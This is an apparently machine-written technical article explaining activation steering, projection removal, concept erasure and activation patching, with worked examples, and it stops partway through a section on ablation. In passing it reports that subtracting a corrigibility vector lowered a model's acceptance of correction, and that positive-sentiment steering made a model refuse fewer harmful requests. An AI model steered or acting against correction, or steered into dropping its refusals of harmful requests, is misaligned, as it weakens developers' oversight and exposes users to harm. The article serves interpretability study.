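# Activation patching and additive steering: removing one direction before adding another, and what causal mediation analysis adds

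## How a language model stores information, and what a direction is

Activation steering and activation patching change what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the parameters set in training, stay the same. In steering, a researcher usually adds a vector to the model's internal state, or removes one, to push the output towards a topic, tone or task. In patching, the researcher copies a piece of internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, mostly to find out which pieces matter for a behaviour. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with causes working through intermediate steps, supplies the vocabulary for stating what such an experiment measures.

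*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A capable model continues it with "8". To do this, it has to infer that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An editor might want the model to answer "6" instead, as if the animal were an ant. The prompt has no "spider" to replace with "ant", so the editor has to make the change inside the model.

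### From tokens to scores

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of "cat", which becomes token 1777 and has an embedding that begins with 0.41. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps and updates at every token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open-weight model that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports on, this vector has 4,096 entries. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is an activation, written h.

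The model then passes the stream through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the stream. Each computes an update and adds it, as in the equations that *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives for the Qwen 2.5 models:

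a = Attention(Norm(h))
h′ = h + a
m = MLP(Norm(h′))
h(next layer) = h′ + m

The final activation is the embedding plus the sum of every block's update. So if someone adds a vector at layer 20, it stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

Layers often cancel part of what the previous layer added. Patrawala and colleagues compared the updates of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, these updates pointed partly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's update opposed it more strongly. Later layers therefore remove some of what a researcher finds in the stream at one layer, and they may also remove some of what an editor adds.

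The "Norm" in the equations affects how much an added vector changes a block's input. Most open-weight models released since 2023 use a version called RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). It divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) Each block normalises its own copy of the input and leaves the stream itself unnormalised. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) relies on this in its proofs. Multiplying h by ten would therefore leave the next block's input unchanged. What a block computes depends far more on where h points than on how long it is, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) puts it. The length of an added vector therefore matters only relative to the length of the activation. A vector of length 5, added at a right angle to an activation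 of length 20, turns it by 14 degrees. Added to an activation of length 200, the same vector turns it by less than a degree and a half.

Most models in the steering and patching literature normalise the input of each block and keep a single stream per position. The OLMo 2 models normalise the output of each block instead, as *LayerRoPE* (2026) notes. Newer "hyper-connection" designs, like those in *GHC* (2026), keep several parallel streams per position, and the blocks read learned mixtures of them.

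After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and takes its dot product with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

For the spider sentence, only two of these scores are of much interest, and the usual measure is their difference. Write u₆ and u₈ for the fixed vectors of the tokens "6" and "8". Then

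logit("6") − logit("8") = (u₆ − u₈) · Norm(h at the last layer)

and this number is also the logarithm of P("6") / P("8"). It is negative while the model prefers "8" and positive once "6" has overtaken it. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and contrast, uses the same construction for the answers "able" and "unable" and calls the difference of the two token vectors the logit difference direction.

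*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several reasons for reporting the logit difference rather than the probability of "6". An update that favors numerals in general raises both logits, and the increase cancels in the subtraction. The difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so each block's update contributes a roughly fixed amount to it. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

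This measure can improve even when an edit merely damages the model. Damage tends to flatten the model's output, which lowers the highest-scoring answer. If "8" falls and "6" stays where it was, the difference improves although the model is no closer to representing ants. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two answers separately as well.

### Directions, readings and projections

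A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space as the activations. The dot product v·h is the activation's reading along v. It is large and positive when h extends far along v, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when h points the other way. Multiplying the reading by v gives the projection of h onto v, which is the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Whatever is left over, r, is at right angles to v:

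h = (v·h) v + r, with v·r = 0

We can check this by hand in two dimensions. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero along v. The calculation is the same with 4,096 entries, only longer.

Researchers usually interpret the direction as a feature and the reading as the feature's strength. That makes sense for sentiment, since a text can be more or less positive. Braun points out that it is less clear for categories such as languages or animals. A model may represent "spider" strongly or weakly, but it isn't clear what a reading twice as large would mean.

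Directions can also overlap. If an editor adds α times a direction v to an activation, the reading along v rises by α, and the reading along any other direction w changes by α(v·w). The second reading stays the same only when v and w are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about ±1/64, but the directions of features that occur together in text can overlap more. Braun cites earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. "Spider" and "ant" are both small creatures with many legs, so their directions may also overlap.

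### Estimating a direction

The simplest way to find a feature's direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the feature, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a mean-difference direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that a single pair of prompts can be enough. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the stream, which made the model's text more positive.

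Subtraction matters because much of every activation has nothing to do with the feature. Suppose an activation h is the sum of a part common to all prompts, a part due to the feature, and a part due to the particular wording. Averaging over many prompts shrinks the third part, but only subtracting a baseline removes the first. Postmus and Abreu (2024) measured the effect of this subtraction in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They averaged the last-token activation over prompts such as "hot:cold, old:" and added the average to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to make it produce antonyms for new words. It did so 20.5% of the time, and 31.2% of the time when they first subtracted a baseline average. On a similar task with countries and capitals, subtracting the baseline raised accuracy from 32.0% to 63.9%.

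The recipe captures every systematic difference between the sets of prompts, including unintended ones. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used several prompt formats to build vectors meant to capture "antonym" from the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block). They added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it processed the word "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The remedy is to vary the features of the prompts that the vector should not capture. For unspoken intermediates like the spider, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages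 over prompts with different cues to the same intermediate and different questions about it, then subtracts the mean over all the intermediates.

The other common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labels such as "about a spider" and "not about a spider". It computes w·h + b, and the sign of the result determines the label. The weight vector w, scaled to length one, is the direction.

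Probe weights and mean differences can differ, because a probe is trained only to separate the classes. Suppose activations have two entries, where the feature adds 1 to the first entry and some unrelated noise n adds the same amount to both. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the change the feature makes. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), since subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. The probe is better for detecting the feature but worse as a vector to add to the stream, because it would also lower the second entry, which the feature doesn't affect. A probe can also read information from an activation that the model itself doesn't use.

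### Concepts, tasks and a working assumption

A concept direction stands for content the model represents, such as "ant", while a task direction stands for what the model is currently set to do. In one experiment from the Claude study, a model is given a history of choices between A and B, including whether the last outcome made it happy or sad, and has to choose again. At the end of the prompt, directions for words like "repeat" have high readings after a happy outcome, and directions for words like "switch" have high readings after a sad one.

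The line between the two kinds is a convention. The study computes its "repeat" direction the same way as its "spider" direction, from one vocabulary word and that word's average link to the model's present and later outputs. "Antonym" could be either kind. Opiełka and colleagues call it a relational concept, but the vectors that make a model produce antonyms are called function vectors or task vectors, two terms that *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats as equivalent. There may still be a real difference behind the convention. Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by their causal effect on the task, and again by how consistently they encoded the relation across formats. In each of four models, the top twenty heads in the two rankings had at most four in common. But this is a difference between ways of finding a vector, so it doesn't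 settle which kind "antonym" is.

All of this assumes that features correspond to directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form, which covers all features, is almost certainly false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak form covers only some features, so no counterexample can refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses, which seems about right.

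Lee and colleagues propose to make the linearity claim testable by restricting it to one model, layer, feature and dataset. The results they survey depend on these choices. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% accurate when they were "mine" and "yours". In two other models, researchers found linear maps for relations that are frequent in the training text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Most papers on steering assume linearity, which is a reasonable working assumption, but success with a sentiment direction in one model is weak evidence that another model represents animals linearly.

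For the spider sentence, we assume that at some layer the activation has a high reading along a "spider" direction and a low one along an "ant" direction, and that later blocks use these readings to work out the number of legs. This assumption holds well enough in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that swapping the two readings changes the answer from "8" to "6". An editor could also add "ant" without removing "spider", remove "spider" without adding anything, or remove "spider" and then add a chosen amount of "ant". Which edit makes the model compute with "ant" while leaving everything else in the activation unchanged? And when an edit changes the answer, how can we tell whether the model uses the activation we edited to reach its answer on an ordinary run?

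## Adding a vector and removing a component

The simplest way to make a model compute with "ant" is to add an "ant" vector and leave the rest of the activation alone. With v for the vector and α for a number that sets the strength, the edit is

h′ = h + αv

The researcher computes v in advance and adds it at a chosen layer while the model runs.

### Where additive steering came from

Turner and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on image generators, where researchers made faces smile by shifting an internal vector. Their own method, activation addition, produced the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. They pad the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, multiply the difference between the two prompts' activations by a coefficient, and add the result to the activations of the user's prompt. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they built a vector from the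 word "weddings" and a blank prompt. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered texts contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, which either matches the behaviour under study or opposes it. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter across all pairs and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction by the developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method worked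 less well for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), where the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it.

### What the addition does to an activation

The edit adds the same vector αv whatever the activation h contains. If h already represents ants strongly, the edit adds as much "ant" as it would if h did not represent them at all. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the result depends on how much of the behaviour was already present.

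Adding a vector also leaves the old content in place. Suppose the "spider" direction s and the "ant" direction a are at right angles, and an activation of length 20 has a reading of 10 along s and 1 along a. Adding 12a raises the "ant" reading to 13 and leaves the "spider" reading at 10. A later block that works out the number of legs now receives both readings, and we can't determine from the algebra which animal's legs it will count.

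Finally, the length changes. For a v of length one,

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(v·h) + α²

so the activation in the example grows from 20 to about 23.8. The next block normalises its input, which undoes the growth by shrinking everything in the activation by 16%. The "spider" reading in the block's input falls, but so does everything else, including whatever represents the fact that the question is about legs. A larger α can therefore drown out the spider only by drowning out the rest of the prompt as well. As α grows without limit, the block's input approaches Norm(v), which is the same for every prompt.

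### Angle and length

Addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets (one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment). For each model and dataset, they computed a mean-difference direction s from 256 pairs of texts and edited the residual stream three quarters of the way through the layers. They described an activation by its length r and its concept score c, the cosine between the activation and s.

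Before steering, the researchers trained linear probes on the raw activations, on the same activations scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Scaling changed the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained only on the lengths scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For these concepts, the information is therefore almost entirely in the activation's direction, which fits with models that normalise the input to every block.

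The length still affected how well the model wrote. To show this, Aparin and Gaintseva set the concept score of every activation to a fixed value γ and multiplied its length by β:

h′ = βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s. They measured the effect on the task (for sentiment, the share of positive texts) and on perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

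| Concept score γ | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 points | +0.84 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 points | +6.02 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 points | +7.33 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 points | +4.83 points |

At γ = 0.7, the extra length nearly halves the perplexity with little change in the task score. But a model whose perplexity has risen 84-fold is still useless, and the steering works less well there than at γ = 0.3. At 0.3, which looks like the most sensible setting in the table, the extra length makes almost no difference. The study therefore gives good evidence that length matters under very strong steering, but much weaker evidence that practitioners need to account for it.

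Every block normalises its input, so it isn't obvious why the activation's length should matter. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which the concept's share of the activation depends only on γ. Another possibility, based on the layer equations, is that lengthening h weakens the effect of later blocks' updates. The next block's normalised input stays the same, but the block adds its update to a longer vector, so the update changes that vector's direction less. If steering leads later blocks to produce bad updates, weakening their effect might limit the damage. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

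### Why the coefficient needs tuning

The same α turns different activations by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva derive how much of s to add to reach a chosen concept score γ:

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

We need α = 6.3 to reach γ = 0.3 from an activation of length 20 at right angles to s. If the activation has length 200 instead, we need α = 63. If the activation has length 20 but already has a concept score of 0.2, α = 2.2 is enough.

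At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the activation's length was 6–9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Over all prompt tokens, it was about as large as the mean or larger in every model, partly because the first token often has an extreme length. Coefficients from different papers are also hard to compare, because some researchers scale v to length one and others, like Turner and colleagues, multiply the raw difference by the coefficient.

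Even for a single activation, more steering isn't always better. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and then fall as α grows. Their proof concerns a simplified model whose logits are linear in the activation, so adding αv raises the logit of token z by αm(z), where m(z) is a fixed slope for that token. Differentiating the softmax then gives

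d log P(z) / dα = m(z) − m̄

where m̄ is the average slope over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to the tokens with the steepest slopes, so m̄ rises. A token gains while its slope is above the average and loses once the average has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the steepest slope of all keep gaining.

Suppose each unit of α of an "ant" vector raises the logit of "6" by 2 and the logit of the word "ant" by 3, and doesn't change the logit of "8". Without steering, the logits of "6", "ant" and "8" are 2, −2 and 4. The probability of "6" is 12% without steering, 79% at α = 2, 50% at α = 4 and 12% again at α = 6, when the model mostly answers "ant". The probability peaks at about α = 2.2. If the logit of "8" were 7 instead of 4, the peak would be at about α = 3.2, so the best coefficient depends on the prompt.

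Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in tests on eleven real language models. But their theory assumes that each context contains only one concept, so it doesn't describe a prompt that already contains the concept of a spider.

Researchers try a range of coefficients and stop before the text deteriorates. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers for this reason. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports the same trade-off for seven styles of question. Each style became more pronounced as α grew, but the score for fluency and format fell at large α.

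### Removing a component

Projection removal takes out the part of the activation that lies along a direction d of length one:

h′ = h − (h·d) d

The amount removed now depends on the activation. In the earlier example, where d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1) gave a reading of 2, the edit leaves the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). The edit doesn't change an activation with no component along d, so applying it a second time has no effect. Subtracting a fixed 2d would instead turn (0.8, −0.6) into (−0.4, −2.2), moving the reading of an activation that had none of the concept from zero to −2.

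*LangFIR* (2026) removed the two directions most specific to one language, such as Polish or German, at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on the other languages.

The experiment subtracted the projections one after the other, which removes both directions completely only when they are at right angles. If h₁ is the activation after removing d₁, then removing d₂ leaves a component of −(h₁·d₂)(d₁·d₂) along d₁, so the second step puts back some of what the first took out. Removing both completely requires projecting out the plane they span.

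### Zero need not mean "absent"

Projection removal sets the reading to zero, but the reading may not be zero when the concept is absent, because the part of the activation common to all prompts can have a component along d. Suppose the reading along "spider" averages 5 on prompts without spiders and 9 on prompts with them. Removing the concept should lower the reading by 4. Setting the reading to zero lowers it by 9, to a value that may be far outside the range the later blocks received in training.

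The centred form of the edit measures the component from a reference activation μ:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

The reading becomes μ·d instead of zero, and the activation stays as it was only if its reading was already at that baseline.

The choice of μ depends on the purpose. If μ is the average over all prompts and half of them mention spiders, the new reading is 7, halfway between the averages for prompts with and without spiders. This is harmless if the aim is to hide spiders from a classifier, because every activation now has the same reading and the classifier can't tell them apart. But the model continues computing with the edited activation, so if it is supposed to behave as though the prompt didn't mention a spider, the spider-free average of 5 is the better baseline.

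### Erasing a whole concept

Setting an activation's component along one direction to zero doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. Concept-erasure researchers therefore use a stricter standard called linear guardedness, which requires that no linear classifier detect the concept from the edited activation better than it could by ignoring the activation.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to remove gender information from word vectors. They trained a linear classifier to tell male-associated from female-associated words, projected out the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained, repeating this 35 times. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Because the method only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the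 information, a language model's MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, may still be able to use it.

Removing directions this way can also do a lot of damage. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method to test how well BERT, an early language model, predicts words without a given grammatical property. Removing detailed parts of speech took 585 of the 768 dimensions and cut accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing 585 random directions cut it only to 56%, so the grammatical information clearly mattered. For the grammatical relations between words, the method removed 738 directions, and accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 12% for random directions. With only 30 dimensions left, it made little difference which directions had been removed.

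The method needs so many directions partly because the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one to remove. In the earlier example of an activation (f + n, n), with feature f and unrelated noise n, the best classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves a component proportional to f + 2n, so the feature is harder to read but still present. The mean difference is (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves (0, n), which does not contain f.

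*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) found this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat, using directions for how pleasant a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) classified best, at about 83% accuracy, but removing it erased almost none of the concept. Removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasure. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) likewise found that one mean-difference projection removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, while disturbing the other relations between words less.

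*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains these results with a theorem: an edit achieves linear guarding if and only if it makes the average activation the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for that class's average activation, so when the average activations are the same, the average scores are too. Under the usual (convex) loss functions, variation around the average can only add to the loss. Removing one direction is therefore enough for a concept with two values. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 directions, whereas 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

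LEACE also makes the smallest average change that achieves this. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the mean difference, μ the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The edit subtracts a multiple of the mean difference, but it uses a classifier's direction, Σ⁻¹δ, to decide how much. For the activation (f + n, n), that direction is proportional to (1, −1) and reads off f exactly. LEACE then subtracts f from the first entry and leaves (n, n), apart from a constant. Ordinary projection leaves (0, n), which also deletes the unrelated n from the first entry, and the model might have needed it there.

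This extra damage can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Spectral attribute removal, an older method that also achieves linear guarding, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from word frequencies alone (2.90). Anyone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

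Even for linear readers, the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit. In the Llama 2 comparison, a classifier trained on fresh examples still did better than chance after LEACE. The guarantee also holds only for the population as a whole. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on image models in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In one test, on chest X-rays, they erased the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. A classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They proved that when an attribute is associated with the task (here, diagnosis), no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear information about the task. Similarly, an edit could remove "spider" on average over all prompts but leave it detectable among prompts about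 legs.

Many experiments remove only the direction of a concept's name, which doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. In models that process images and text, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that activations usually carry more of a concept than its name's direction expresses, so it used a set of directions for each concept. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found something similar in a specially built model, where removing any single unit of a block had almost no effect although the block as a whole mattered. If removing one "spider" direction doesn't change the answer, the model may still be using information about the spider from another direction.

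### Fixed and proportional subtraction compared

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, compared subtracting a fixed vector with subtracting in proportion to what is there. They wanted to reduce sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks ("experts") and usually runs only a few of them for each token. To find a direction, they compared activations on the same question with and without a stated opinion from the user, keeping the answer fixed. For the output o of a model component, the two edits are

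fixed: o′ = o − c‖d‖ d̂
proportional: o′ = o − c(o·d̂) d̂

where d is the average difference, d̂ is the same vector at length one, and c sets the strength. At c = 1 the second edit is projection removal, and above 1 it reverses the component. They tried values from 1 to 10.

They measured the "belief push", which is how far the stated opinion shifts the difference in logits towards the user's preferred answer. They also tested the edited models on mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The last three columns give each score as a percentage of the unedited model's.

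| Model | Subtraction | Belief push removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | fixed | 42% | 72% | 92% | 101% |
| OLMoE | proportional | 77% | 100% | 86% | 102% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | fixed | 31% | 65% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | proportional | 87% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| Granite | fixed | 38% | 75% | 99% | 93% |
| Granite | proportional | 60% | 103% | 80% | 66% |

The proportional edit removed more of the push in every model and did far less harm to mathematics. Hassani and colleagues attribute this to the edit leaving activations alone when they contain no sign of a stated opinion. Their explanation follows from the algebra but doesn't fit the other results. Fixed subtraction did better on MMLU in all three models and much better on TruthfulQA in two. One possible cause is the baseline problem, since the formula measures from zero and so also edits questions without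 an opinion whenever their normal reading isn't zero. The test is also narrow, because both edits acted only at the last token, where the model chooses between answer options. The experiment is good evidence that proportional subtraction removes more of an unwanted behaviour, but whether it preserves more of the model's other performance depends on the benchmark.

### When addition alone is enough

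Removing a direction first is unnecessary if nothing in the activation competes with the new content. When the component along the old direction is already at its baseline, centred removal does nothing, so the result is the same as adding alone. For example, the wedding vector can be added directly because an ordinary prompt has no topic that competes with weddings.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested addition with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts on unrelated prompts. The experiment ran the text generated under steering back through the model without steering and measured the concept's reading. The reading moved in the intended direction for 48 of the 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and for 36 in a 7-billion-parameter one, but the shifts were small. The smaller model hardly ever used the concept's name, with or without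 steering.

Addition alone is also the right choice for testing whether a model notices an injected concept. A researcher might add a vector for "ant" while the model is working on an unrelated text, then ask whether it detects anything unusual. The concept is meant to be out of place, and the rest of the activation should stay unchanged. If the researcher also removed a component, a "yes" might be a response to the removal. Even without a removal, the model might be responding to the disturbance rather than the concept, so the test needs a comparison with a random vector of the same length.

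## Activation patching and causal tracing

The result of adding or removing a vector depends on how well the researcher has estimated its direction. Activation patching avoids this estimate because the researcher copies a whole activation from a run on another prompt.

### One patch, step by step

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. For the spider sentence, the clean prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A suitable counterfactual is "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", where the answer is "6". Both should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The experiment then goes as follows:

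1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (or "cache") its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one site with its saved clean value. A site might be the residual stream at one layer and position, or the output of one attention head.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual from this mixture of clean and counterfactual activations.
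5. Compare the logit difference with its values in the two unpatched runs.

The clean answer is "8", so we take the difference as LD = logit("8") − logit("6"). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the whole gap between the unpatched runs:

score = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

Suppose the logits of "8" and "6" are 6 and 3 in the clean run, 3 and 5 in the counterfactual run, and 5 and 4 after the patch. Subtracting the second logit from the first gives 3, −2 and 1, so the score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, which means the patch recovered 60% of the gap. The patch raised the logit of "8" as well as lowering that of "6", so it did more than damage the model.

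The researcher repeats this for every site of interest and looks for high scores. Some high scores are uninformative. For example, overwriting the last layer's activation at the last token always gives a score of 1, because the logits depend only on that activation.

The counterfactual prompt determines what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching between the English sentence and an Italian one locates the parts that deal with language. Patching misses any processing that is the same for both prompts. A block that recognises the spider sentence as a question about legs may be essential to the answer, but patching it changes nothing because it does the same thing in both runs.

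### Denoising and noising

The experiment above is an example of denoising, which copies a clean activation into the counterfactual run. A high score shows that this activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer on the counterfactual prompt. Noising copies a counterfactual activation into the clean run. If the model no longer gives the clean answer, the original activation was necessary for it.

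Noising and denoising can give different results for the same site. Suppose noising our site lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2, or 20% of the gap, while denoising it recovered 60%. One explanation is that a second site also carries "spider" and later layers need only one of them. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, denoising finds both sites in this case, because either one restores the answer, whereas noising may find neither. If the later layers need both sites, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising one alone doesn't restore it.

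A site can also be sufficient even if the model computed nothing there. A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean computation before it, so patching in that activation alone can restore "8" without showing where the model inferred the spider.

Spare copies occur in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then name one of them again as giving something to the other. If the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model continues it with "Mary". A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads took over part of the copying. Patching one site at a time can therefore make an important head look minor.

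*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of several models twice, once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. These are causal effects that differ by an interaction. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the counterfactual only changes one word from singular to plural, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For the Mary and John sentences, the correlation was 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

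Using very similar prompts has a drawback, because they make the two procedures agree partly by testing less. Exchanging the names still leaves one name repeated, so a component that only detects repetition responds the same way to both prompts. Several heads that help detect repetition ranked highly when the prompt used three unrelated names but dropped out when the names were exchanged.

### Ablation

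Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that is supposed to contain no relevant information. If h(x) is the output on prompt x, the common choices are:

zero ablation: h(x) → 0
mean ablation: h(x) → the average of h over a reference set of prompts
resample ablation: h(x) → h(x′), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random

In noising, unlike in resample ablation, the researcher designs the other prompt to match the first. The terms aren't settled, though, and Heimersheim and Nanda also call noising "resample ablation".

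Setting a component's output to zero has the same problem here as in projection removal, because later layers may rely on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead. Replacing the output with its mean over the reference prompts removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what is constant. For a name mover head, this removes the information about which name the head outputs but keeps the information that it outputs a name.

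Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that harms the model least. For the median component on the Mary and John task, this constant caused 11% as much harm as zero, 18% as much as a resampled value and 33% as much as the mean. None of these replacements retains any information about the prompt, so the extra harm must come from spoofing. The usual ablations therefore mostly measure the effect of giving later layers a misleading value.

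The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from matched counterfactual prompts. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for their optimal constant.

### Wrong content and no content

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, treat this disagreement as a source of information. They call their measure Interchange-Sobol sensitivity. For each attention and MLP block, they replaced the output at the last token of the prompt, once with the same block's output on another prompt and once with zero. They then calculated

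sensitivity = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 × variance of Y)

where Y is the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one, and Y′ is the same difference after the edit.

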